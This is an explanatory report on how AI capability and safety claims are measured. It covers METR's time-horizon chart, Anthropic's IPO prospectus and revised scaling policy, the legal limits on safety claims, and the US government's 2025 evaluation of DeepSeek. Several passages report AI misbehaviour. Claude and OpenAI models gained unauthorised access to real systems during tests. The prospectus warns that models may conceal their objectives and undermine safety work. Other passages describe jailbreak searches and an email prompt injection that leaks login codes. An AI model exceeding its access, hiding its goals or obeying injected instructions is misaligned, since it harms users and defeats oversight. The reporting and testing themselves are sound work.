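The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that technology optimists use METR's chart to argue that general intelligence is close, while people worried about AI safety use it as evidence of approaching catastrophe. It also reports that some chief executives have changed strategy because AI might eventually replace whole departments, but points out that the chart doesn't measure how many jobs AI can displace. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says that many of the screenshots that researchers, engineers and businesspeople post online imply that AI may soon replace a large share of office workers.

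People who work for AI developers have noticed how persuasive the chart is. Transformer quotes Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, who called it "many people's first introduction to the case that AI will be a big deal". Wang made the remark in a letter about 2025, and it is much milder than Sequoia's forecast.

Sydney Von Arx of METR told MIT Technology Review that people overinterpret the chart in several ways. The journalist Derek Thompson quoted her in an article arguing that AI will probably have less economic impact than most of its boosters predict, but cause more chaos than sceptics believe.

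Investors have good reason to care about the chart. Programming is a large market, and a fund that invests in software companies for ten years needs to know how fast AI is improving at programming. Sequoia underestimated the growth rate, since the doubling time has fallen to about half the figure it used. METR's author still stands by the long-run trend as the paper's most important result, along with the projection to one working month.

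The publicity has also brought the chart to people worried about AI's dangers. foxphilip, in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, calls it a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, a review of AI risks backed by many governments. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario about AI escaping human control, has called it the best benchmark available for predicting very capable AI. Sequoia, however, acknowledged that agents make mistakes and sometimes go in the wrong direction but didn't mention weapons, self-copying systems or any other danger that led METR to measure time horizons.

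The chart's value to an investor depends on what the investor is buying. The research group Epoch AI found a recent acceleration in AI progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in these fields, which makes it easier to train models on them. For its November report, METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement. It asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, although Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score. These results are more encouraging for someone investing in a coding assistant than for someone investing in an AI recruiter.

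### What METR stands to gain

METR depends on donors. In its *Progress Report September-November 2025* (2025), it sought about $5 million for each of its main areas of work in 2026, including measuring capabilities and assessing the risk of losing control of AI. Donors are more likely to pay for that work if AI seems to be advancing quickly. METR therefore has some interest in a steep curve, though a chart that proved wrong would damage the reputation it relies on for donations.

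Developers have limited control over the chart, because METR can test a model once it is on sale, but much more over studies of what happens inside their companies. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR let Anthropic redact non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, saying it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still freely state its main conclusions about risk, and it disclosed which important evidence was missing.

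Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up as a warning that AI might be less than a year from fully taking over its own improvement. A shareholder could take the same estimate as a reason to buy, but neither Mowshowitz nor the shareholder could examine most of the evidence behind it.

METR also has personal ties to the industry. One author of the 2025 paper had moved to Anthropic by the time it appeared. But METR doesn't seem to be trying to inflate the results. In March 2026 it corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, and sceptics got some of their best arguments from its list of misreadings.

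METR's choice of tasks is more likely to bias its results than its funding is. METR mostly uses tasks that a computer can grade, and developers train their models extensively on such tasks. METR's author wrote that to avoid overstating what models can do in ordinary work, METR would essentially have to build more realistic tasks than developers use for training, which is hard.

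## Anthropic's share offering and its reputation for safety

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026, and by late November investors impressed by METR's chart could buy shares in the company, whose models appear on it. A prospectus has to interest buyers, as a launch post does, but buyers can sue if it misleads them. The State of AI, a website that covers the industry, argued that this gives Anthropic's warnings new weight. For years, talk of extinction did the company little harm and set it apart from its rivals. In the risk factors section of a prospectus, the same talk is a legal statement of what managers believe could go wrong.

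The argument works better for reassurances than for warnings. A company may be sued for leaving out a risk that later materialises, but it loses almost nothing by listing one that doesn't. Lawyers therefore include nearly every risk they can think of, likely or not.

### What the prospectus tells investors

Nolan counted about 94 pages of risks in Anthropic's roughly 300-page filing. In one risk factor, Anthropic acknowledges that its "safety-focused positioning" may attract business customers. In another, it warns that delaying releases could slow it relative to its rivals. A safety failure would probably do more damage to Anthropic than to a developer without a reputation for safety, but the caution that prevents such failures also reduces sales.

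For readers of safety scores, the most important passage is Anthropic's warning to investors that its ability to measure how aligned its models are "may decline" because they have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. Anthropic also warned that a misaligned model could undermine the work meant to catch it, because models do a growing share of the company's research, including safety research.

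If that ability does decline, a good score will mean less each year. Suppose two models each have ten serious problems, and an audit catches 90% of them in the first model but only 50% in the second. It finds nine problems, then five. The company could truthfully announce that its audit had found 44% fewer problems, although the number of problems had not changed. Anthropic's launch-day comparison of Mythos 5 with an earlier model is reassuring only if the audit was equally good at finding problems in both.

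Readers disagreed about how frank the filing was. Nolan thought its risk disclosures were perhaps the wildest from any company preparing to go public, citing one warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and another that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, complained that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly and played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety.

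The two were making different comparisons. Anthropic's prospectus is alarming next to an ordinary one, but its leaders have said more alarming things elsewhere. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%. The warnings that Nolan quotes give no probability. An investor who took Amodei's figure literally would see a much riskier investment than "could" suggests.

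Mowshowitz also found that the business plan centered on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. By his account, Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. It would accept outside evaluators working inside the company without waiting for others to do the same, but would slow its releases only as part of an industry-wide arrangement.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objected that the filing covers little of the risk to people who aren't investors, and proposed a second prospectus written for the public. Securities law doesn't require one because it protects people who buy shares. A company therefore has to describe harm to outsiders only where that harm could also damage the business.

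### The pause commitment that Anthropic dropped

In September 2023, Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised to pause if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. This promise was the kind of costly signal that Imbrie, Daniels and Toner call "tying hands".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 without the unilateral commitment to pause. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that such promises made little sense if competitors kept going. The new policy separates what Anthropic recommends for the industry from what it will do itself. Anthropic now publishes periodic risk reports and a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of goals, and the policy has rules for outside review of the reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which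 took effect in July, keeps these parts.

Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reads the change most harshly. It points out that Anthropic sets the goals in its roadmap and grades its own progress, and that the company was worth around $4 billion when it promised to pause. By the time of the share sale, investors valued it at about 375 times as much, so a pause would have put far more money at risk. If a company drops a promise once it becomes expensive to keep, the promise was a weaker signal than it seemed.

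Kaplan's argument is still somewhat persuasive. If Anthropic stopped and its rivals didn't, the world might get the same dangerous models slightly later, from less careful developers. But any developer could make that argument, and a promise to slow down only if everyone else does requires nothing of a developer until everyone else agrees. Anthropic may be right about the strategy, but it has given up one way to distinguish itself from a less careful rival.

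Outside reviews could make up for part of the loss. A reviewer with good access can find that a risk report is wrong, which would embarrass Anthropic. But the reviewer can't stop a release, and Anthropic can limit what the public sees, as it did when it removed most of the best evidence from the METR assessment.

Some descriptions of Anthropic still suggest that its old promise to pause unilaterally is in force. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reports that in September, Anthropic defended its record by pointing to its tests for dangerous abilities and to its scaling policy. The newspaper described the policy as one that "sets out when to slow development or strengthen safeguards". This description gives little indication that Anthropic had dropped the promise seven months earlier.

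### Tests that reached real systems

The same article notes that Anthropic had reported cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during controlled evaluations. Errors in the set-up had left real systems within the models' reach. Anthropic's pre-release audits had not predicted this behaviour.

A badly configured test explains how a model could reach a real system, but not why it continued once it got there. The model may have assumed that everything it could reach was part of the exercise, as Mythos 5 apparently did in UK AISI's separate incident. The behaviour would then be less sinister but not much safer, because a customer's systems could also be misconfigured, and the customer would want the model to stop and ask.

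The incidents are also a rare check on the audits, because normally nobody knows what an audit has missed. Here, a model did something serious that the auditors' earlier work hadn't predicted, in circumstances they hadn't set up to test it. A few incidents can't show what share of problems the audits miss, but they make the prospectus's warning about measurement seem less like a routine legal precaution. Anthropic raised its published estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment afterwards.

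OpenAI disclosed a similar incident in July, in which one of its models broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, during a test. The incidents therefore don't show that Anthropic is less safe than OpenAI. They became public partly because the companies chose to report them, so an investor who punished every disclosure would reward developers that looked less closely for problems.

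### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It begins by complaining that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI that could escape human control "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and calls on readers to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good".

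The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe. Max Tegmark, who wants to slow AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants to speed it up, both signed, as did Will Fithian, the statistician who had studied METR's time horizons. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety and was one of Ren's co-authors on the safetywashing study, said the signers disagreed on almost everything else, according to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026).

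A few signers had their own commercial interests. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company, and Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose open-weight models compete with Claude. Most of the others were academics or campaigners with no competing product.

The Center for AI Safety made three charges in its announcement, and the evidence for them varies. The first is that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors as a core advantage. Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus supports this. Anthropic could answer that it wants a careful developer to achieve it first, but the signers reject that reasoning because a less scrupulous company could make the same argument.

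The charge that Anthropic weakened its scaling policy is also accurate, at least about the promise to pause. Saying it did so "quietly" is less fair, since Anthropic published the new version and Kaplan explained it to a national magazine.

The charge about lobbying is harder to assess. In 2024, Anthropic asked California legislators to narrow an AI safety bill, SB 1047, then wrote that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. A year later it endorsed a milder bill, SB 53, which became law. Rozen reported for Reuters that on 10 June 2026 Anthropic urged Congress to require independent safety tests for the most powerful models and not to block state AI laws without a rigorous federal law in place.

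Yet Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Richard Blumenthal wrote to the Trump administration in October that executives from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI had privately objected to a plan for mandatory testing, and that the government had then made it voluntary. Li summarised the letter, which cited press reports, in *共和党斥AI危险论，民主党质疑“大厂”影响特朗普AI政策，要求披露监管框架修改过程*. A White House office had drafted the plan in May. It called for a 60-day government evaluation of frontier models, with power to block unacceptable ones. Anthropic may have disliked the details of that plan and still wanted mandatory tests in some other form. The senators asked for the correspondence, which would help to settle the matter.

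One weakness of the statement's central claim, also found in launch posts, is that it does not compare companies on safety. It accuses both Anthropic and its rivals of racing to build superintelligence, but singles out Anthropic because only Anthropic presents itself as the safety company. That is a reasonable complaint about advertising, but it would not tell a customer choosing between Claude and GPT-6.2 which was safer, and the customer might wrongly conclude that Anthropic was the worse company.

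Anthropic's reputation for safety also affects its recruiting. Semafor's *Anthropic’s conflict with Washington complicates its IPO* reports that most of Anthropic's disputes with the White House had strengthened its standing with the engineers it was trying to recruit. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, joined Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety. He resigned in September and accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, his former employer, of "gambling with our lives". He told The Wall Street Journal that the safety work at Anthropic was sincere but hard to protect while competitors kept advancing.

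Anthropic responded to Coxon that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had always been open about the risks. It said it supported a lawful and verifiable way for the whole industry to pace releases. This only partly answers the statement's charges. An outsider could compare safeguards by trying the same jailbreaks on several companies' models, but strong safeguards against misuse do not address the worry about what self-improving models might do on their own.

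### What public officials asked for

Public pension funds own large amounts of stock, so the officials who oversee them had a direct interest in the offering. In October, New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Anthropic to pause it until the company had resolved concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic contacted him within days, but the company went ahead with the sale.

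Officials from Maryland, Illinois, Colorado, Connecticut and New Mexico then wrote to Amodei and the board. Eastmoney's *Anthropic上市前遭质疑 美国五州民主党官员要求提高透明度* (2026) lists what they wanted before trading started:

- an explanation of how Anthropic would manage the existential risks it had warned about, including loss of control and models that extort people or enter real systems without permission
- an end date for the founders' special voting rights, and more information about how the company's trust works
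- public reports on how delaying a model would affect revenue, cash flow, debt payments and profit.

The request about voting rights concerns who can require Anthropic to be cautious. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people it affects and its stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the directors. However, the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz notes that they and the employees can together overrule the trust. Anthropic has defended the structure as protecting its safety mission from short-term commercial pressure, but it also protects the founders from shareholders who think the company is being reckless.

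The reports on delays would be more useful for judging safety claims. Outsiders could only guess how much Anthropic gave up by withholding Mythos Preview, but a report on each delayed model would let investors tell expensive delays from cheap ones. The reports might also discourage caution, since managers would have to show shareholders exactly what every delay cost. In *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, Sharma (2026) offered investors the simpler test of whether the people with authority to stop a release would still use that authority after the company had missed a revenue target.

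Bernie Moreno, a Republican senator, wanted Anthropic to warn less. He wrote to Amodei on 5 October that it was contradictory to invite Americans to share in the company's growth while telling them its technology might end in human extinction, and urged him to talk more about the benefits. The state officials had noticed the same tension, but Moreno's remedy would have left investors less informed.

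### The listing and the analysts

Despite this, Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above its proposed range, and raised more than $81.3 billion, a record for a first public offering. The valuation in Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) implies that the buyers got about 5% of the company. The shares began trading on the Nasdaq the next day under the symbol ANT. They opened at $111.50, rose briefly to $114.99 and fell to about $95 by mid-afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

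The share price doesn't show what investors thought of Anthropic's safety record. They may have believed the company's claims, or believed the critics and expected to make money anyway. A catastrophe that killed millions of people would mostly harm people who own no Anthropic shares, so even perfectly informed investors would give it too little weight.

Analysts do try to break a company's prospects into parts. PitchBook (2026), a firm that sells data on private companies, gave Anthropic 8.2 out of 10 as of 2 June, before the prospectus was public. It combined five ratings:

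| Dimension | Weight |
|---|---|
| Revenue quality | 25% |
| Capital efficiency | 20% |
| Governance optionality | 20% |
| Moat durability | 20% |
| Compute independence | 15% |

A moat is an advantage that rivals can't easily copy. The formula doesn't include safety scores or other test results, so an analyst who cares about one has to use it to judge something the formula does include. For instance, UK AISI's finding that GPT-5.5 had roughly matched Mythos Preview after 23 days would be evidence that a moat built on hacking skill isn't durable. A reputation for safety might make a moat more durable, since rivals need years to build one.

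The weights limit how much such a judgement can change the total score. A moat rating one point lower would reduce the total by 0.2. PitchBook expected the score to end up between 7.5 and 8.8 once the prospectus came out. The moat rating would have to fall by three and a half points to lower the total from 8.2 to 7.5 on its own.

Safety could have a larger effect through revenue. PitchBook rated Anthropic's revenue quality at 9.2, the highest of the five AI companies it compared, partly because it estimated that existing customers were spending 40% more each year. At that rate, $100 million of business would grow to $274 million in three years without any new customers. If an embarrassing incident cut the growth rate to 30%, the total would be $220 million, a fifth less. An analyst who expected customers to care about safety would therefore have good reason to put a value on it, even if the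 valuation didn't include any test results directly.

The analyst Morningstar interviewed for *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* treated a misbehaving model as an operational risk that grows as agents get more autonomy. He said it could hurt investors through lawsuits, tighter regulation, slower releases and lost trust among business customers. He also expected Anthropic to have more to say about the problem than almost any other AI company, because safety is central to its brand. His approach makes sense for pricing a share. It counts a model's failures only when a customer, court or regulator makes the company pay for them.

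### Which safety claims the law reaches

The strictest rules apply to the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in an offering can sue the company over a false statement or misleading omission that a reasonable investor would think important. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. If Anthropic's shares fell to $60 because such a statement came to light, a buyer who paid $83 could claim up to $23 a share. For the roughly 980 million shares in the offering, the total would be about $22.5 billion, though Anthropic could reduce it by showing that part of the fall had another cause.

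The rule is harder to use against opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion isn't a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, although a company can still mislead investors by omitting facts about the basis for its opinion. A company could safely say "We believe our safeguards are strong" if its managers believed it and had reasonable grounds, but it would risk liability if they withheld a test result that contradicted this. Courts also tend to dismiss claims over vague praise, such as a company calling itself responsible.

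A warning may also mislead investors if it presents a risk as hypothetical when it has already happened, as the federal appeals court that covers California held in a 2023 case against Facebook. Anthropic wrote that bad actors had "already" used AI in major cyberattacks. In discussing misalignment, however, it wrote that problems in its internal use of models "could" lead to models operating outside its intended controls. Claude models had already entered real systems during tests. A court would consider the whole filing, including any disclosure of those incidents, before deciding whether "could" misled anyone.

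Launch posts and system cards are not part of the prospectus. Investors can still sue over them under Rule 10b-5, the general ban on securities fraud, but they must show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true. The listing makes such lawsuits more practical because a misleading safety claim can now move a public share price.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the largest models from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from those models, or about how they manage that risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue also may not mislead the public about whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. The law exempts statements that were "made in good faith" and reasonable in the circumstances.

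The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and it must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. Only California's attorney general can sue for the penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation, far less than a misleading prospectus could cost Anthropic.

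In February 2026, in an early dispute over SB 53, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework called for. OpenAI denied this, saying the framework didn't require those safeguards for that model. The dispute depended on the framework's wording, and a developer that writes a vague framework has more room to argue that it complied.

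Applied to the kinds of claim that appear in launches, the two sets of rules leave large gaps:

| Claim | SB 53 | Securities law |
|---|---|---|
| The model hasn't crossed our biological weapons threshold | Reaches it directly | Reaches it if investors would care |
| This model is harder to trick than its rivals | Usually misses it, because most such attacks aren't catastrophic | Reaches it if it is false and important to investors |
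| This is our most truthful model yet | Misses it | Usually misses it if the score is accurate |
| METR tested the model | Large developers must report how far outsiders took part in assessing catastrophic risk | Reaches it only if the wording misleads investors about something important |
| We take safety seriously | Probably too vague | Probably too vague |

Consumer law covers part of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive advertising, and in 2025 it acted against Workado for advertising a detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate when it was 53% accurate in testing. Workado's number was wrong, but misleading launch claims mostly involve accurate numbers, and a developer could defend almost any of them by producing the result.

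Regular outside audits would make it harder for developers to publish only their flattering results. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who can see every test a developer ran, including those left out of the launch post, could notice selective claims that readers could not detect, but one who checks only whether the company followed its own procedures would probably miss them.

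## The United States government's 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek

In 2025, American companies and then the American government published safety results for models from DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor. DeepSeek had released R1 that January. R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek let anyone download the weights and had reportedly spent about $6 million on training. American developers were spending far more, so they and their government had something to gain from finding faults in R1.

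### Two tests by interested parties

On 31 January 2025, Cisco, which sells network equipment and security software, published the results of a test that its researchers had run with the University of Pennsylvania. They drew 50 prompts at random from HarmBench, a public benchmark of 400 harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime and misinformation. For each prompt, a program searched for a jailbreak that would get R1 to answer, and it succeeded all 50 times. Cisco called the results "alarming", and Fortune (2025) reported that the model "failed every single test".

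The other models' scores got less attention. According to SecurityWeek, the attacks succeeded 26% of the time against o1 and between 36% and 96% against the rest. At 96%, the weakest of R1's rivals blocked only two of the 50 prompts. Meta's Llama 3.1 did almost as badly as R1, according to a press report quoted in a forum thread, *DeepSeek's safety guardrails failed every test researchers threw at its AI chatbot*. In the same report, Cisco's DJ Sampath argued that o1 was the right comparison because it was also a reasoning model. That comparison is reasonable for a customer who needs a reasoning model, but it also produces the widest gap.

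Cisco suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". To test this, researchers would have to train similar models by different methods and compare them, whereas Cisco had examined one finished model. A commenter on the post offered a simpler explanation, that DeepSeek had put little effort into safety. Llama 3.1's poor result also counts against Cisco's theory, since Meta had spent much more on training.

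Cisco, which sells a security product called AI Defense, advised businesses to buy protection from third parties and mentioned that its test method resembled the one in AI Defense. It did publish the sample size, the main settings and the cost of the test, which was under $50. Readers asked in the comments for the full procedure and for examples of what R1 had written.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed much less about his company's own test of DeepSeek than the government did about its evaluation. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview published on 5 February, Schneider (2025) asked him whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek. Amodei replied that Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about biological weapons that people can't find on Google or easily find in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model had done "the worst of basically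 any model we'd ever tested", with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever".

Amodei gave no scores and didn't say how many questions Anthropic had asked. Listeners couldn't tell how useful the model's answers were, and a model that never refuses may still lack the information to help anyone. He said he didn't think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", though he thought they might be within a year or so.

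DeepSeek was a new competitor for Anthropic. In the same interview, Amodei called for tighter controls on chip exports to China and mentioned that Anthropic had just released a defence against jailbreaks. But he based his case for export controls on how capable DeepSeek's model was. He brought up the bioweapons test later, while urging DeepSeek's engineers to take safety seriously.

### The government's report

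CAISI had no model to sell, and it published far more detail. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI also had to assess "adversary AI systems", foreign influence through them, and the state of international competition. So the government had already classed Chinese models as an adversary's before CAISI tested any of them for the report.

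CAISI also answered to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who had a view on the subject. According to NIST, he turned the US AI Safety Institute into CAISI in June 2025, and CAISI's duties include working to "ensure U.S. dominance" of international standards. A unit with that mission can still measure accurately, but it has a reason to prefer flattering comparisons, as a developer does when writing a launch post.

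The 69-page report appeared on 30 September 2025. CAISI tested three DeepSeek models: the original R1, its May update R1-0528, and the newer V3.1. It compared them with Anthropic's Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, cheaper GPT-5 mini, and open-weight gpt-oss. The 19 benchmarks included public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other federal agencies.

The announcement gave only a few numbers. Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* supplied more from the full report:

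| Test | DeepSeek | American models |
|---|---|---|
| Hijacked agent tries to send out login codes | 37% (R1) | 4% |
| Hijacked agent sends phishing emails | 48% (V3.1) | 0% (leading model) |
| Model answers malicious requests under a jailbreak | 94% (R1-0528) | 8% |
| Model repeats misleading party narratives in English | 5% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
| Model repeats misleading party narratives in Chinese | 12% (V3.1) | 2–3% |
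| Model solves hacking puzzles (Cybench) | 40% (V3.1) | 74% (GPT-5) |
| Model fixes real software bugs (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% (V3.1) | 63–67% |

For its headline comparisons, CAISI used whichever DeepSeek model did best, which was R1-0528 on security and V3.1 on performance. That choice favoured DeepSeek, but it also means the headline results don't all describe a single model that a customer could use.

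### Hijacked agents

CAISI used AgentDojo, a public testing framework from researchers at ETH Zurich, to test for hijacking. According to NIST, the framework simulates an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and a bank. In a typical scenario, a user asks an agent to summarise some emails, one of which contains hidden instructions to send the user's login codes to a stranger. The attack succeeds if the agent sends the codes.

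Agents based on R1-0528 followed such instructions 12 times as often, on average, as agents based on the American frontier models. A small change in the lower rate can change this ratio a lot. In the login-code test, R1's rate was 37%, about nine times the American rate of 4%. If the American rate had been 2%, the ratio would have been over 18, although R1 would have been no more dangerous to use. The 37% is therefore more useful than the ratio to a business deciding whether to let an agent read its email.

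The ratio also depends on which American models CAISI counted. Its "frontier" models were GPT-5 and Opus 4, which customers can use only through an online service. CAISI wrote in the full report that gpt-oss matched or exceeded the robustness of all the DeepSeek models, which allows for a tie with the best of them. A company that wants a downloadable model can therefore expect a smaller advantage from choosing gpt-oss, and perhaps none over R1-0528.

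### Malicious requests

The comparison with gpt-oss strengthens CAISI's case on jailbreaks. Gpt-oss is also an open-weight model, so DeepSeek's decision to release its weights can't explain the whole gap. When the researchers used a well-known jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, while the American models answered 8%. DeepSeek's models helped with most of the requests about harmful biology, hacking and cybercrime, and gpt-oss did not.

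The 8% doesn't mean that American models resist jailbreaks in general. Developers have had time to train their models against a well-known technique, and the same models may fail against a newer one. Cisco's program, which searched for a jailbreak to fit each request, had succeeded against o1 about a quarter of the time. But an unskilled attacker is likely to try the well-known techniques first, so a model should at least resist those.

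How much the 94% matters depends on who is using the model. A criminal who downloads the weights can train the refusals away, as a reader pointed out in the forum thread about Cisco's test, so better jailbreak resistance in R1-0528 would barely have slowed that criminal down.

By contrast, a shop that builds a customer-service chatbot on R1-0528 wants to keep the refusals, and its customers can only type prompts. For the shop, the 94% figure is a useful warning to add its own filter.

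### The cheaper American model

The finding on cost was the most surprising, because DeepSeek was famous for low prices. CAISI found that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 to reach similar performance across 13 benchmarks. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identified the American model as GPT-5 mini.

A model with a low price per token can still be expensive if it writes more or needs more attempts. Suppose one model costs $1 per million tokens and uses three million to finish a job, which comes to $3. Another costs $1.50 per million but needs only 1.3 million, which comes to $1.95. The second model costs 35% less per job despite its higher list price. CAISI counted retries and the use of software tools, according to Ticong, which makes its figure more useful to most customers than a price list.

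CAISI's cost finding became broader as people repeated it. CAISI had compared V3.1 with one small American model, but the heading in the announcement was that DeepSeek models "cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* (2025) reported that American models in general cost around 35% less to operate, which CAISI hadn't found for GPT-5 or Opus 4. MeriTalk understated the difference by writing that DeepSeek models cost 35% more. If GPT-5 mini costs 35% less than V3.1, V3.1 costs 54% more than GPT-5 mini (1 ÷ 0.65 = 1.54).

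None of these percentages applies to someone who runs V3.1 on their own machines, because they pay for hardware and electricity instead of tokens.

### Party narratives

For the political test, CAISI wrote 190 open-ended questions about China's history, politics and foreign relations, and asked them in English and Chinese. It then checked the answers for Chinese Communist Party claims that it considered inaccurate or misleading. The score is the average percentage of the party's talking points that a model agrees with in its answer to each question (NIST, 2025). For example, if CAISI had listed five talking points for a question about Taiwan and an answer repeated one of them, it would score 20%.

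CAISI's headline finding was that DeepSeek models echoed four times as many of these narratives as American models. For V3.1, the detailed figures suggest a ratio of about two in English and at least four in Chinese, so an English-speaking customer would notice a smaller difference than the headline implies. Even in Chinese, V3.1 left out 88% of the narratives.

Such a score can miss censorship, because a model that refuses to answer repeats no talking points. *Controlling information in the age of AI* describes a test of three Chinese chatbots with more than 100 prompts on about 30 topics. DeepSeek refused most often of the three. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Chinese artificial intelligence distorts perceptions* gives an example. In 2023, China's ambassador to France said that former Soviet republics had no effective status under international law. When the service asked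 about the remark, DeepSeek often replied that it was unable to answer. It described older events, such as Estonia's return to independence in 1991, fairly neutrally.

These tests support CAISI's broad finding that DeepSeek's models favour the party's version of events, but their results differ on the effect of language. The chatbots in *Controlling information in the age of AI* gave almost identical answers in English, French, Japanese and Mandarin, whereas V3.1 scored more than twice as high in Chinese as in English in CAISI's evaluation. Refusals may explain some of this difference, since one test counted them and the other probably didn't.

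China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) had already cited data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528 was the most strictly controlled model DeepSeek had released by June 2025. It was also the DeepSeek model that best resisted attacks in CAISI's tests. A customer who chose it for security would therefore also have got tighter political control.

R1's political controls could also be weak. In the Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek says Xi Jinping is a dictator* (2025), a researcher who was not a computer scientist described trying to corroborate Cisco's result by questioning R1 in Korean about subjects that China censors. R1 was willing to make statements like the one in the title.

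### "American AI dominates"

In NIST's announcement, Lutnick said the report was "clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He added that it showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

CAISI's researchers had been more careful. MeriTalk quoted their statement that including a model in the report did not assert its "superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general". They also called the results preliminary and warned that their measurements were "known to have methodological limitations". Some of this is probably standard legal caution, since CAISI also reported that the best American model won on almost every benchmark.

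The results support Lutnick's claim that DeepSeek was behind, but the size of the gap depended on the subject. In hacking, GPT-5 solved 74% of the Cybench puzzles and V3.1 solved 40%. In software engineering, the gap was 12 percentage points (67% to 55%), meaning the leading model solved 22% more tasks. Daily Security Review described the gaps in question answering and some knowledge tests as narrower. "Trailing far behind" is fair for hacking but too strong for the rest. Lutnick was more precise in a post on X, writing that DeepSeek lagged "especially in cyber and software engineering".

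According to NIST, CAISI later found three instances in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench hacking puzzle by finding a solution online, and none for R1 or R1-0528. Even if all three counted toward GPT-5's 74% score, and each involved a different one of the 40 puzzles, removing them would lower the score to 66.5%, still 26.5 points above V3.1's.

"American AI dominates" is a claim about two countries, but CAISI compared four models from two American companies with three from one Chinese company. It left out Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi K2, which a reader of the Tom's Hardware article thought would have been a tougher opponent. DeepSeek released a newer model, V3.2-Exp, the week the report came out.

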